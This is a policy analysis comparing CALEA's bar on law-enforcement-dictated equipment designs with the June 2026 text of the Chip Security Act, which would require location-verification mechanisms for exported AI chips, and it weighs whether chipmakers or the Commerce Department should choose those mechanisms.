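# CALEA's bar on government-dictated equipment designs, and whether the same rule suits AI chips

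## What CALEA requires and what it stops law enforcement from dictating

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 United States statute, requires telephone carriers to keep their networks capable of lawful wiretaps. But it does not authorize the police or the FBI to require a specific equipment design or prohibit a feature. This limit, or "design bar" for short, is in section 103(b)(1) of the Act (47 U.S.C. 1002(b)(1)).

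When a law requires a public-interest feature in privately designed equipment, someone has to choose how to provide it. Members of Congress drafted the Chip Security Act, for example, so that exported AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, would carry some mechanism for showing whether they have been diverted to a place or user that export law does not allow. Under CALEA, the regulated companies choose the method first, and a regulator can overrule them. The usual summary, "the government can't dictate design," omits the regulator's power to do so.

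### Why Congress acted

For decades a wiretap meant attaching a listening device to the circuit that belonged to one telephone number. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a background paper by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how that stopped working. Until 1984 AT&T set the standards for the American telephone system and built or approved the equipment in it. After an antitrust settlement broke the company up, regional companies and their new competitors bought different equipment on different schedules, while computers replaced electrical switches. A telephone number no longer pointed to a fixed line, since a subscriber could forward calls and a cellular call could pass from one carrier to another. The FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which technology had hindered authorized surveillance. According to *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to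 the Government* (1994), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, 54 came from cellular systems with too little capacity for the taps, 33 from an inability to capture dialed digits at the same time as the audio, and only 10 from call forwarding. Earlier law already required a company to help once a court had ordered a tap, but no court had decided whether the company also had to design its system so that taps would work.

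### The four capability requirements

Congress answered that question in section 103(a), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*. Given a court order or other lawful authorization, a carrier's equipment must be capable of four things:

1. Isolating the target's communications quickly and letting the government intercept them, without sweeping in anyone else's, either as they happen or later if the government accepts the delay.
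2. Isolating the target's call-identifying information, the dialing and signaling data that show where a call comes from and where it goes, so far as the carrier can reasonably get at it, and in a way that lets the agency match the data to the call. If the agency has authority only to record numbers and not speech, the data may not disclose the subscriber's physical location beyond what the telephone number itself gives away.
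3. Delivering both to the government in a format that it can send over its own lines to a place away from the carrier's premises.
4. Doing all this unobtrusively and with a minimum of interference to the subscriber's service, while protecting the privacy of communications outside the order and the secrecy of the tap.

None of the four requirements specifies a component. The third comes closest to specifying hardware, but the House Judiciary Committee interpreted it loosely, explaining that a carrier may hand over an intercepted digital signal in digital form and the agency has to work out whether it is voice, fax or data. The committee also wanted the requirements to be "both a floor and a ceiling", so that law enforcement would get no more access than it had before.

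The duty falls on carriers, the companies that buy and run the equipment. Manufacturers have a secondary duty under section 106 to supply their carrier customers with the necessary features in reasonable time and at a reasonable charge. Congress left out "information services" such as e-mail, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later extended the law to broadband access and to internet telephone services that connect to the public telephone network. Section 105 covers the security of the switching premises and who may activate a tap there.

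### Reading the design bar

The limit comes directly after the four requirements. CALEA, as codified in the U.S. Code, "does not authorize any law enforcement agency or officer" either "to require any specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features, or system configurations" or "to prohibit the adoption of any equipment, facility, service, or feature". Both limits cover providers of wire or electronic communication services, manufacturers of telecommunications equipment, and firms that supply carriers with support services. This group is wider than the one that must meet the four requirements. For example, section 103(a) does not require an e-mail company to make its system tappable, but the company is still covered by the rule that CALEA does not authorize law enforcement to dictate designs.

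An FBI agent can complain to a carrier that a target's call data are not arriving, but nothing in CALEA lets the agent tell the carrier which part to install. CALEA does affect design in general. The House Judiciary Committee acknowledged that carriers would have to design and build their switching and transmission systems to meet the requirements. But when several designs would meet them, the agency cannot require a specific one. Congress did not define "specific," and the text gives no test for deciding when a detailed demand amounts to a specific design. The difficult case is a demand that names no product but is so detailed that only one product satisfies it.

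Under CALEA, the police cannot delay or block a new service on the ground that it makes wiretaps harder. Encryption is the clearest example. Under section 103(b)(3), a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communication unless the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt it, and the committee added that a carrier could deploy encryption without keeping the means to decrypt communications. Carriers have less freedom with most other features. If a new feature makes wiretaps harder, the carrier must still meet the four capability requirements, and a court may later order it to comply.

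Congress widened the bar late in the process. The bill that the committee reported on October 4, 1994 gave law enforcement no power over the design of "features or system configurations" or the adoption of a "feature or service". The text enacted on October 25 added equipment and facilities to both lists, which expressly brought physical apparatus within the bar.

### What the wording leaves open

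CALEA's phrase "does not authorize" is weaker than "may not". The House Judiciary Committee's summary of its bill used the stronger phrase, saying that law enforcement "may not dictate system design features". The enacted sentence keeps anyone from reading that power into CALEA, but it does not expressly cancel a power that comes from elsewhere.

That difference mattered in 2016, when the government asked a federal court to make Apple help the FBI get into an iPhone. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their jurisdiction. Stanford CIS (2016), from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, argued that section 103(b)(1) limits the government's authority to dictate any specific equipment design or software configuration to a manufacturer, including those for device security. Apple (2016) argued in its reply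 brief that the government could not use the All Writs Act to circumvent CALEA, and that Congress had refused to grant the power the government was seeking. This argument is reasonable, because a court should hesitate to find in a general statute a power that Congress considered and declined to give. But it depends on how CALEA fits with other law, and section 103(b)(1) alone can't settle that because it covers only what CALEA itself authorizes. On either reading, a later Congress could pass a statute that expressly gave an agency power over design. CALEA is therefore a precedent for AI chip legislation, but it does not bind legislators.

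The sentence also names only law enforcement agencies and officers, so it doesn't cover the FCC. PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* reproduces section 229(a) of the Communications Act, which requires the FCC to make whatever rules are necessary to implement CALEA. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* notes the FCC's conclusion that it may also use section 229(a) to take enforcement action against carriers that fail to comply. Section 107(b) also lets the FCC write technical requirements. Congress therefore left the federal government some say over design, but gave it to a regulator that must weigh other interests as well, rather than to the agencies that want the wiretaps.

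Under the bar, the FBI may still recommend an interface and offer to pay for changes, but it may not insist on one. Title IV of the Act, which covers a fund for paying carriers, calls for an implementation plan with "an explanation of law enforcement's recommended interface".

### How the bar works in practice

A rule that states only results can leave a company unsure whether it has done enough, and can leave an agency with nothing if every company interprets the rule differently. Sections 107 and 108 deal with both problems.

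Section 107(a) first requires the Attorney General to consult industry associations and standard-setting organizations, along with representatives of equipment users and state utility commissions. Some of this consultation began before the Act passed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the FBI published its surveillance requirements in July 1992 and condensed nine requirements into four after the Act passed, to match the statute. A joint committee of carriers, manufacturers and law enforcement had been meeting since March 1993, with one chairman from industry and one representing the Attorney General. More than 200 people took part, though only 40 to 60 did so consistently.

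Under CALEA's safe harbor, a carrier counts as compliant if it follows publicly available technical requirements or standards that an industry association, a standard-setting organization or the FCC has adopted to meet section 103. Manufacturers get the same protection for their duty under section 106. The protection does not depend on the FBI's approval of the standard, and the Telecommunications Industry Association published its wiretap standard in 1997 over law enforcement's objections.

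A carrier can also ignore the standard and meet the four requirements some other way. The House Judiciary Committee stressed this, partly for a constitutional reason. Congress was letting private bodies write rules with legal effect, and the committee wanted to show that courts would allow it. It cited a 1908 Supreme Court decision that upheld a similar delegation to the American Railway Association, over the standard height of drawbars on freight cars. The committee considered CALEA's delegation even easier to defend because compliance with the industry standard was "voluntary, not compulsory", and because the FCC kept control through its power to reject the standard and substitute its own.

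Under section 107(a)(3), a company may deploy a technology or service even if industry has not written a standard for it, but the company must still meet its obligations under CALEA. Without a standard to follow, it has no safe harbor, which gives industry a reason to finish the standard.

Section 107(b) supplies the way out of a deadlock. If industry fails to issue a standard, or if a government agency "or any other person" believes the standard is deficient, the agency or person may petition the FCC to set technical requirements by rule. The FBI comes to this process as a petitioner, on the same footing as a privacy group or a rival carrier. Whatever the FCC adopts must:

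- meet the capability requirements by cost-effective methods;
- protect the privacy and security of communications that nobody has authorized the government to intercept;
- minimize the cost to residential telephone customers;
- serve the national policy of encouraging new technologies and services;
- allow a reasonable time and reasonable conditions for compliance and for the move to the new standard.

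The committee's bill had neither of the two cost tests. Congress added them before enactment, which made it harder for the FCC to adopt a standard simply because it would be the most useful to investigators.

Courts enforce CALEA, and the U.S. Code's *Enforcement orders* requires a court to make two findings before issuing an order. It must find that no other technology or carrier's facilities are reasonably available to law enforcement, and that compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology or would have been if the company had acted in time. The court must then set a reasonable deadline, considering the company's good faith and the effect on its business. Under Section 108, a court may not make a carrier provide more wiretap capacity than the Attorney General has agreed to pay for. It also may not make a carrier modify equipment deployed on or before January 1, 1995, unless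 the government pays or the carrier has since replaced or substantially upgraded the equipment. A carrier faces penalties after an order. Judge Tatel (2000), in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, put the possible fines for failing to meet the Act's requirements at up to $10,000 a day.

Cost can excuse a carrier from complying. Under section 109 the FCC decides, on petition, whether compliance is reasonably achievable for newer equipment. It considers ten listed factors, including national security, residential rates and competition, and any others it finds appropriate. If the FCC finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable and the Attorney General declines to pay the extra cost, the law deems the carrier compliant. The carrier can then lawfully run equipment that does not deliver the wiretap. Congress accepted some gaps in coverage so that industry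 could control design and deployment.

### Performance standards, design standards and proof

In regulatory terms, Congress chose a performance standard over a design standard. A performance standard, such as "Deliver the target's call data to the agency," specifies the result and lets the regulated firm choose the means. A design standard, such as "Install this interface card," specifies the means, which could be a particular component, protocol or configuration.

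A carrier told only what result to deliver can use a card, a software change or a separate machine elsewhere in the network, and can switch when a cheaper method appears, but it may not know until a real wiretap whether an agency will accept the result. A carrier told to install a card in every switch knows exactly when it has finished, but it may still send no usable data if calls have moved to a part of the network that the cards do not reach.

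Compliance with a standard can be established through self-certification or conformity testing. In self-certification, the maker declares that its product complies, and nobody outside the company tests it before sale. In conformity testing, someone other than the maker tests the product against stated criteria. Either method can be used with either kind of standard.

| | Self-certification | Conformity testing |
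|---|---|---|
| **Performance standard:** "deliver the target's call data to the agency" | The maker declares that its switch delivers the data | An outside laboratory places a trial call and checks that the data arrive |
| **Design standard:** "install this interface card" | The maker declares that the card is in the switch | An outside laboratory checks the installed card against the specification |

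CALEA's four capability requirements are performance standards. The industry's technical standard is mostly a design standard, since it sets out the features, specifications and protocols that carriers use to provide access to calls and call data. Under the safe harbor, a carrier that follows the industry standard counts as compliant, but a carrier may also meet the requirements another way and defend its approach if challenged.

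The Act requires very little proof of compliance. A carrier or manufacturer does not have to pass an outside test before putting equipment into service. The arrangement is closest to self-certification, but the company does not even have to file a declaration that the equipment meets the four requirements. A defect may go unnoticed until an agency tries to carry out a court-ordered wiretap and it fails.

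The route is also less optional once the FCC steps in. In 1999, after petitions from the Justice Department and the FBI, the FCC ordered carriers to provide several capabilities that the industry standard had left out. Most of these still specified only results, such as telling law enforcement when someone joins a conference call or goes on hold. One was harder to classify because it specified both a result and a type of equipment. As Tatel described it, carriers had to use tone-detection equipment to list every digit a caller dialed after the call connected. The court vacated that requirement in 2000 on grounds of statutory interpretation, privacy and cost. It did not rely on the design bar, which does not bind the FCC.

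## How the Chip Security Act divides choices between government and chipmakers

The United States already requires a license to export advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issues these licenses with no presumption of approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The controls are weakest after the sale, when a buyer can ship the chips to someone else. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters story, describes how chips sold legally abroad repeatedly end up in China. Representative Bill Huizenga, in *UNANIMOUS*, a press release on his Chip Security Act, blamed smuggling networks and front companies. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026) also traced the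 bill to a report on the use of Nvidia chips by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. That August he drafted a version to attach to the annual defense bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a reworked text 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, and in late June Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the next year's defense bill. The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's, according to Gungor and Guldogan's *US House passes defense authorization bill* (2026).

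On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, had agreed to put it in the final defense package. Her sources said the bill had undergone "minimal changes," but negotiators had not released the text, and Congress still had to pass the package. The June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), is therefore the fullest guide to the likely law. Much in it depends on single words such as "may" and "direct," so even minimal changes could matter.

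### The required outcome

Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce has one year from enactment to require a chip security mechanism for every covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Covered products are AI chips, and computers containing them, that fall under certain export control classifications and are designed or marketed for data centers. The rule excludes ordinary central processors, network switch chips and any chip inside the United States.

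This is a performance standard, like CALEA's four capability requirements, but three phrases narrow it.

A "destination of concern" is a country under a United States arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that the Secretary adds. The required check therefore concerns countries rather than users. If a licensed buyer in Malaysia sells its chips to an unlicensed company there, the chips have not gone to a destination of concern. To cover that case, the bill as introduced, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, separately required license holders to report credible information that a chip had reached the wrong user. The check also misses a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data center abroad, because the chips never move. A different bill, the Remote Access Security Act, addresses that case.

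The mechanism must also use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, so the first round of requirements cannot depend on technology invented later. This wording makes the dispute over feasibility legally important. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That position has been harder to defend since November 30, when Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its own tool for verifying where chips are. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces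 lawmakers*.

Under the third and least conspicuous phrase, Commerce must impose the requirement "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report that Commerce itself writes. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March committee text, which had "to the maximum extent practicable" in the same place. A critic could have argued under that wording that Commerce had settled for less than was practicable, but under the June wording a Secretary who recommends a modest set of mechanisms need only require a modest set. The recommended set must "effectively detect diversion and smuggling", which limits this discretion somewhat. It must also be technically feasible and cost-effective and preserve American technology leadership, and those aims can favor a weaker mechanism.

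### Four accepted kinds of mechanism

The bill as introduced defined a chip security mechanism only as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure. Chips had to be "outfitted" with mechanisms that carried out location verification. The August 2025 draft, in Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, added a list of examples, and the June 2026 text has a revised form of it:

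1. Periodic audits or inventories at the destination approved for the buyer.
2. Periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for. These can come from a company with its headquarters in the United States, from its subsidiary, or from another entity that the Secretary considers reliable. The Secretary must also determine that the American company or subsidiary verifiably certifies its continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal.
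3. Ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server at a known place exchanges signals with the chip through secure software or firmware.
4. Any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary determines can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

Only the third item necessarily involves software or firmware working with the chip. An auditor can count chips in a rack without the chips being modified. An American cloud company that runs its own data center in Norway might satisfy the rule with a signed declaration, and the chipmaker would have nothing to design. The Act could mostly require inspections and paperwork, or mostly require firmware, depending on which items Commerce accepts. The Congressional Budget Office read the committee's version just as broadly, describing mechanisms that might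 include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers.

An audit is a chip security mechanism by definition, but like any mechanism on the list, it must still enable "reliable verification," and a careless one would not. The word "periodic" is a weakness because, as Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out, it does not imply random inspections. She adds that a company with warning of a visit can move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring inspections at short notice, which nothing in the June text would prevent.

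The attestation option comes closest to self-certification, but the data center operator who signs vouches that the chips are still there, not for how they work. The June text also allows more signers than the August 2025 draft, which accepted only companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries.

### Who chooses among the mechanisms

Several clauses suggest that Commerce would choose from the list of mechanisms, although a chipmaker could read the list as letting it pick the cheapest. Commerce must begin an assessment on the day of enactment and, within 210 days, send Congress a report identifying the mechanisms that "the Secretary plans to propose". It must propose regulations by day 270 and issue the final rule within a year. The Secretary may also require mechanisms that "vary by geographical region and by party," after weighing national security, foreign policy and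 the risk of diversion. For example, Commerce could accept an annual attestation from an American company in Norway but require ping-based checks for a new cloud provider in Malaysia.

Rehman also reads the March version to mean that one mechanism is enough to comply and that Commerce decides which one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), says that the bill requires the Commerce Department "to establish chip security mechanisms". Leaving the decision to Commerce is the better reading of the June text as well. Nothing obliges Commerce to narrow the list, so the Secretary could still write a rule that lets exporters choose among all four mechanisms. But that choice would depend on the Secretary's rule, and a later Secretary could withdraw it.

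Chipmakers keep the engineering decisions that follow from that choice, unless Commerce makes them. If Commerce requires ping-based verification, for example, the June text does not specify a protocol, cryptographic key or firmware, but it also does not stop Commerce from specifying them. The text guarantees industry a consulting role, whereas under CALEA industry writes the standard. The Secretary of Commerce must seek input from companies in the chip supply chain, security experts and academics, and must incorporate their feedback.

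The June text also leaves open who has to comply, which CALEA settled in the statute. It attaches the requirement to the product, and the Secretary must ask the public how to clarify "the categories of persons subject to this requirement". The Act does not direct Commerce to apply the rule to companies that only fabricate chips for others, so the burden would probably fall on designers such as Nvidia, exporters, or data center operators.

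Commerce also decides whether companies must report failures. The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, once the company has had reasonable time to check or repair it. Under such a duty, a company would have to report a chip that had stopped responding, even without evidence of smuggling. Rehman's quotation from the March text has "includes" where the June text has "may include," so the drafters made a compulsory duty optional between March and June.

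### Later requirements and the cost of circumvention

Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce must assess whether to improve the first mechanisms. If the Secretary considers an enhanced mechanism appropriate, the Secretary "may" require it within two years of completing the assessment. The bill as introduced and the August 2025 draft both used "shall." Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes, and under the June text they might never become compulsory.

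As part of this assessment, Commerce must estimate what it would cost to tamper with chips "at-scale" or otherwise get around the methods it has examined. Scale matters for export control because a smuggler with a well-equipped laboratory might defeat almost any check on one chip, but might not be able to repeat the attack cheaply on ten thousand more. If an attack needs skilled work on each chip, smuggling in bulk becomes slow and expensive, but if it needs only copied software, the added cost per chip is close to zero.

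The 210-day report must cover the cost of implementing mechanisms, but the circumvention estimate is not due until the later assessment, a year after the first mechanisms become compulsory. No figure in that estimate would by itself disqualify a method, so a Secretary could report that defeating a check costs five dollars a chip and still leave the check in place.

The estimate has been in the text since the bill's introduction, but the rest of the assessment has become milder. The May 2025 version had Commerce examine ways to verify what workloads a chip is running and to change how a chip functions after someone acquires it illicitly. Both items were gone by August 2025. The June text still has a general item covering "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use.

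### The waiver

The Secretary of Commerce may also waive any part of the Act after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. A waiver requires three findings, which the text joins with "and": that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that the government's other export control powers have not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips outside the rule. Congress must receive at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis.

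The waiver responds to the concern that buyers might turn to a foreign chip without tracking. Unlike section 109 of CALEA, the June text does not let an individual company petition for relief based on cost, and it has no fund to cover a chipmaker's expenses.

### What the rules of construction leave open

In the June text, the list headed "Rules of construction" looks most like CALEA's design bar. It begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to," and two of its items concern design. One covers mechanisms that may hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism," or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes it stop working outside a permitted area. The other item covers a location verification mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware".

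In this list, "does not direct" means only that the Secretary has no duty to require a kill switch. The list does not ban kill switches or hardware mandates. Its wording is weaker than CALEA's "does not authorize," which also falls short of a ban.

If another clause gives the Secretary discretion, the rules of construction do not clearly take it away, because not directing an action is different from forbidding it.

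If a Secretary of Commerce decided in 2029 to require a kill switch in chips bound for one region, the department's lawyers would cite the power to require enhanced mechanisms. They would also cite the definition, which includes hardware-enabled measures and ends in an open category. Opponents would reply that the Act is about verifying where chips are, which a kill switch does not do. They could add that the drafters removed the language about changing a chip's functionality, and that Congress would hardly have singled out kill switches if it did not care whether the Secretary required them. The opponents seem to have the better argument, but they would have to rely on inference, whereas a clause with the words "does not authorize" would let them cite the text.

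The Secretary's position is stronger on hardware. The definition expressly includes hardware-enabled mechanisms, and the reservation applies only to location verification, so it does not mention a tamper sensor that detects when someone opens the casing. The reservation has also narrowed. In August 2025 it covered any "hardware-based" location check, which might include one that relied on a key already built into the chip. The June version covers only checks that need physical changes. The August draft also reserved mechanisms that would "undermine" cybersecurity, while the June text reserves only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it.

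### The two laws compared

The table sets CALEA against the June 2026 text.

| | CALEA | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| **Who states the outcome** | Congress, in four capability requirements | Congress, in one phrase about reliable verification, which Commerce applies as far as its own recommendations go |
| **Who picks the means** | Carriers and manufacturers, usually through an industry standard; the Act gives law enforcement no power to require a specific design | Commerce decides which kinds of mechanism to accept, and may vary them by region and party; companies design whatever it leaves open |
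| **Who judges compliance** | The FCC rules on disputed standards, and a court must make findings before it orders a carrier to comply | Commerce, under export control law |
| **What counts as a pass** | Meeting the four requirements, or following a published standard; no number | "Reliable verification," with "significant confidence" for mechanisms outside the three named kinds; no number |
| **Who may add requirements** | The FCC, by rule, after a petition, subject to tests of cost and privacy | Commerce, after its own assessment, giving priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity |

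CALEA divides these jobs among industry, the FCC and the courts, while the June text gives most of them to Commerce. Commerce, which polices smuggling, would also choose the mechanism, judge whether it works and decide whether to strengthen it. Unlike CALEA, the text has no safe harbor and no provision for petitioning against a deficient standard.

Commerce would also start with more leverage than the FBI has ever had over carriers, because a chip exporter needs permission for the sale itself, while a carrier can launch a service without the FBI's permission. When the Congressional Budget Office analyzed the committee's version, it did not count license conditions as mandates on business because nobody has a right to an export license. The only mandate it found was the duty of companies without licenses to supply information on request. It also expected BIS to deny more license applications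 under the bill.

Without a safe harbor, a chipmaker has to rely on Commerce's rule to learn what "reliable" means. Neither law sets a numerical pass mark. CALEA requires a carrier to isolate a target's calls quickly but doesn't say within how many seconds, and the industry standard supplied much of the missing technical detail. The missing numbers are at least as important for chips. A ping-based check might place a chip within 100 kilometers of a server or within 1,000, and near a border that difference could determine whether the check can show that the chip is in a permitted country. Commerce would also have to decide how often a chip must respond, how long it may go without responding, and how many false alarms are tolerable. It could also use the circumvention estimate as a pass mark, accepting only mechanisms that cost more to defeat than a smuggler could earn from the chip.

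## The case for leaving the design to chipmakers

If Congress stated the result it wanted and let each chipmaker decide how to achieve it, Commerce would not need to choose among mechanisms. This is the available position closest to CALEA. Congress arrived at CALEA's bar on government-dictated designs by reworking an FBI proposal that had alarmed much of the communications and computer industry.

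### The FBI's 1992 proposal

In 1992 the FBI asked Congress for a "digital telephony" law that would have covered nearly every electronic communications system in the country. The draft would have given service providers and the owners of office switchboards three years to make their systems tappable. It required them to give investigators a target's messages during transmission, wherever the target went, without including anyone else's messages or degrading the service. A company that failed to comply risked a penalty of $10,000 a day. The Attorney General could grant exemptions, but the draft included no criteria for them.

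Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, put a critical analysis of the draft into the Congressional Record in *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (Leahy 1992). The analysis came from a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), AT&T, IBM and Microsoft. The coalition accused the FBI of "imposing new engineering standards that go far beyond any existing law" and warned that the draft could force changes to public e-mail, office computer networks and the bulletin boards that hobbyists ran on personal computers. Courts had authorized only 856 wiretaps on the content of communications in 1991, while the country had more than 138 million telephone access lines. The coalition suggested spending money on the particular lines investigators needed instead of burdening all of them.

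The draft was mostly a performance standard, although the phrase "engineering standards" suggests that the FBI wanted to specify equipment. The coalition itself described "very broadly stated functional standards", and much of its complaint was that nobody could tell what they required. It asked, for example, whether an e-mail system would have to alert its operator every time a suspect opened a message, and whether the law would rule out systems that let people send and receive messages from many places without notice.

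A law can avoid specifying components and still leave companies little freedom over design, because the result it requires may be so broad that every product needs rebuilding, or so demanding that only one design achieves it. To have real freedom, chipmakers would also need a narrowly defined result and some way to learn in advance what counts as achieving it.

### The 1994 bargain

The coalition wanted Congress to reject the proposal and let technical working groups continue their discussions. The House Judiciary Committee decided that cooperation was not enough, because participation in the joint committee of telephone companies and law enforcement was voluntary and nobody could enforce its recommendations. But the House committee accepted much of the coalition's criticism, and its bill limited the duty to telecommunications carriers, gave law enforcement no authority over specific designs,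 and let industry bodies write the technical standards first. The House committee called its approach to new services "the exact opposite" of the original versions, which would have kept a service off the market if the police could not tap it.

EFF's *House Telecommunications Subcommittee Considers Digital Telephony Proposal* (1994) reports that at a hearing on September 13, 1994, witnesses from EFF, the Telecommunications Industry Association and the United States Telephone Association still questioned whether the FBI had shown a need for any law. They agreed, however, that the bill was substantially better than the FBI's earlier proposals, and they counted its "prohibition of government design authority" among the improvements. This is a participant's account, since EFF's policy director, Jerry Berman, was one of the witnesses. FBI Director Louis Freeh also wanted the bill and called its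 passage that year "a drop-dead issue for us". The bill would place a duty on companies that courts could enforce, but would let the companies decide how to meet it.

The House Judiciary Committee trusted industry with the design because it expected companies "whose competitive future depends on innovation" to look for ways to meet the requirements without delaying new services. Each carrier could also choose where in its network to intercept each communication, so not every component had to comply. A comparable rule for chips might let an operator verify a sealed rack or a whole building instead of checking every processor.

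Control over the standards also gave industry some control over the cost of compliance. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, testified in August 1994 that this cost would depend largely on technical details that industry had yet to write.

### Why regulators often prefer performance standards

This preference extends beyond wiretaps. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible instead of telling companies how to comply.

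One reason to leave the design to chipmakers is that they know more about their products than regulators do, including which cryptographic keys and firmware their chips already contain and what a change would cost. Representative Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia illustrates the gap. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Nvidia's representatives reacted to the Chip Security Act's tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Meanwhile, Nvidia's trade association was publicly calling the same measures potentially infeasible.

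If Foster is right, Nvidia was better placed than Commerce to design a mechanism. But Commerce needs some of Nvidia's knowledge even to set a performance standard, because it has to decide how demanding the standard should be. A company that understates what it can do may get an easier one.

Letting chipmakers choose the method also helps when chips are used in different settings. Trade associations have objected that many data centers are "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks. Chips there cannot exchange signals with a distant server, so their operators could not comply with a rule requiring ping-based checks everywhere. *The Chip Security Act*, an undated defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of an AI safety nonprofit, answers that these operators could use on-site audits or certifications instead. This is a good argument for allowing more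 than one mechanism, although Commerce could also accommodate air-gapped sites by writing separate rules for them.

Designs also change, but a design written into a regulation stays there until the agency amends it. Chip location checks are at an early stage. *The Chip Security Act* (2025), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes a prototype that a small team of software engineers built in a few weeks on Nvidia's H100 chip with readily available software. The foundation concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof mechanisms built into the hardware, but says the hardware would probably need significant further research. Unlike new hardware, a firmware update could also reach chips that Nvidia has already exported.

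Under a performance standard, a chipmaker could release the firmware now and switch to hardware when it was ready, without waiting for Commerce to rewrite a specification. But the company would have little reason to switch if the firmware still met the standard. To create one, Commerce would have to raise the required reliability over time, and under the June text it may decline to do so.

A single mandated design would also be a single point of failure. If every exported chip used the same protocol, a smuggler who found a flaw in it could exploit that flaw on every manufacturer's products. If companies built different mechanisms, the smuggler would need a separate attack for each. But if Nvidia used one tool across all its data center chips, a flaw in that tool would affect all of them, whether Nvidia or Commerce had chosen it. An industry standard with a safe harbor could create the same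 problem by encouraging every company to adopt one approach.

Officials who choose a design also choose which companies profit from it. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), which the company published with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, urges Congress to pass the bill and predicts that location verification would probably be the main way of monitoring chips. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it has a commercial interest in that outcome. That doesn't make its technical claims wrong, but it shows why a detailed mandate would attract lobbying. Under a performance standard, a chipmaker could buy a system from a company like GeoComply or build its own, and Commerce would only have to judge whether the system worked.

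### What the bill's supporters argue

Supporters of the Chip Security Act use several of these arguments, but they start with the scale of smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. GeoComply cites an estimate by a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, that smuggled chips make up as much as 40% of China's capacity to train AI models and 30% of its capacity to run them. These figures are uncertain because those involved hide what they do.

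The Action Fund then argues that without verification the government has two bad options. It can restrict exports to every country where smuggling is a risk, which pushes those countries towards Chinese suppliers, or it can allow the exports and accept the smuggling. Verification would let American companies sell more chips to trusted buyers.

This argument works best when the worry is chips being physically moved. The Standard reported that on November 17, 2026, Commerce said it would limit chip shipments to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese AI developers have been getting computing power. A location check would not prevent that access if the developers only rent the chips, because the chips would not move.

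Supporters also say the bill leaves the method to industry. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in July 2025 that the bill "does not prescribe or endorse any particular method of location verification". At the time, the bill did not list accepted mechanisms. Dorsey (2026) wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that companies could decide which method suited them and that the bill "gives the industry autonomy over process while ensuring accountability".

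Both descriptions are closer to CALEA than the June text is, because that text lets Commerce choose the mechanism. Dorsey recognizes that Commerce could require "secondary mechanisms". She also says there is no "mandatory, standardized requirement" to use the location monitoring service Nvidia already offers, and that this is what is missing. Her position is hard to reconcile with letting companies choose.

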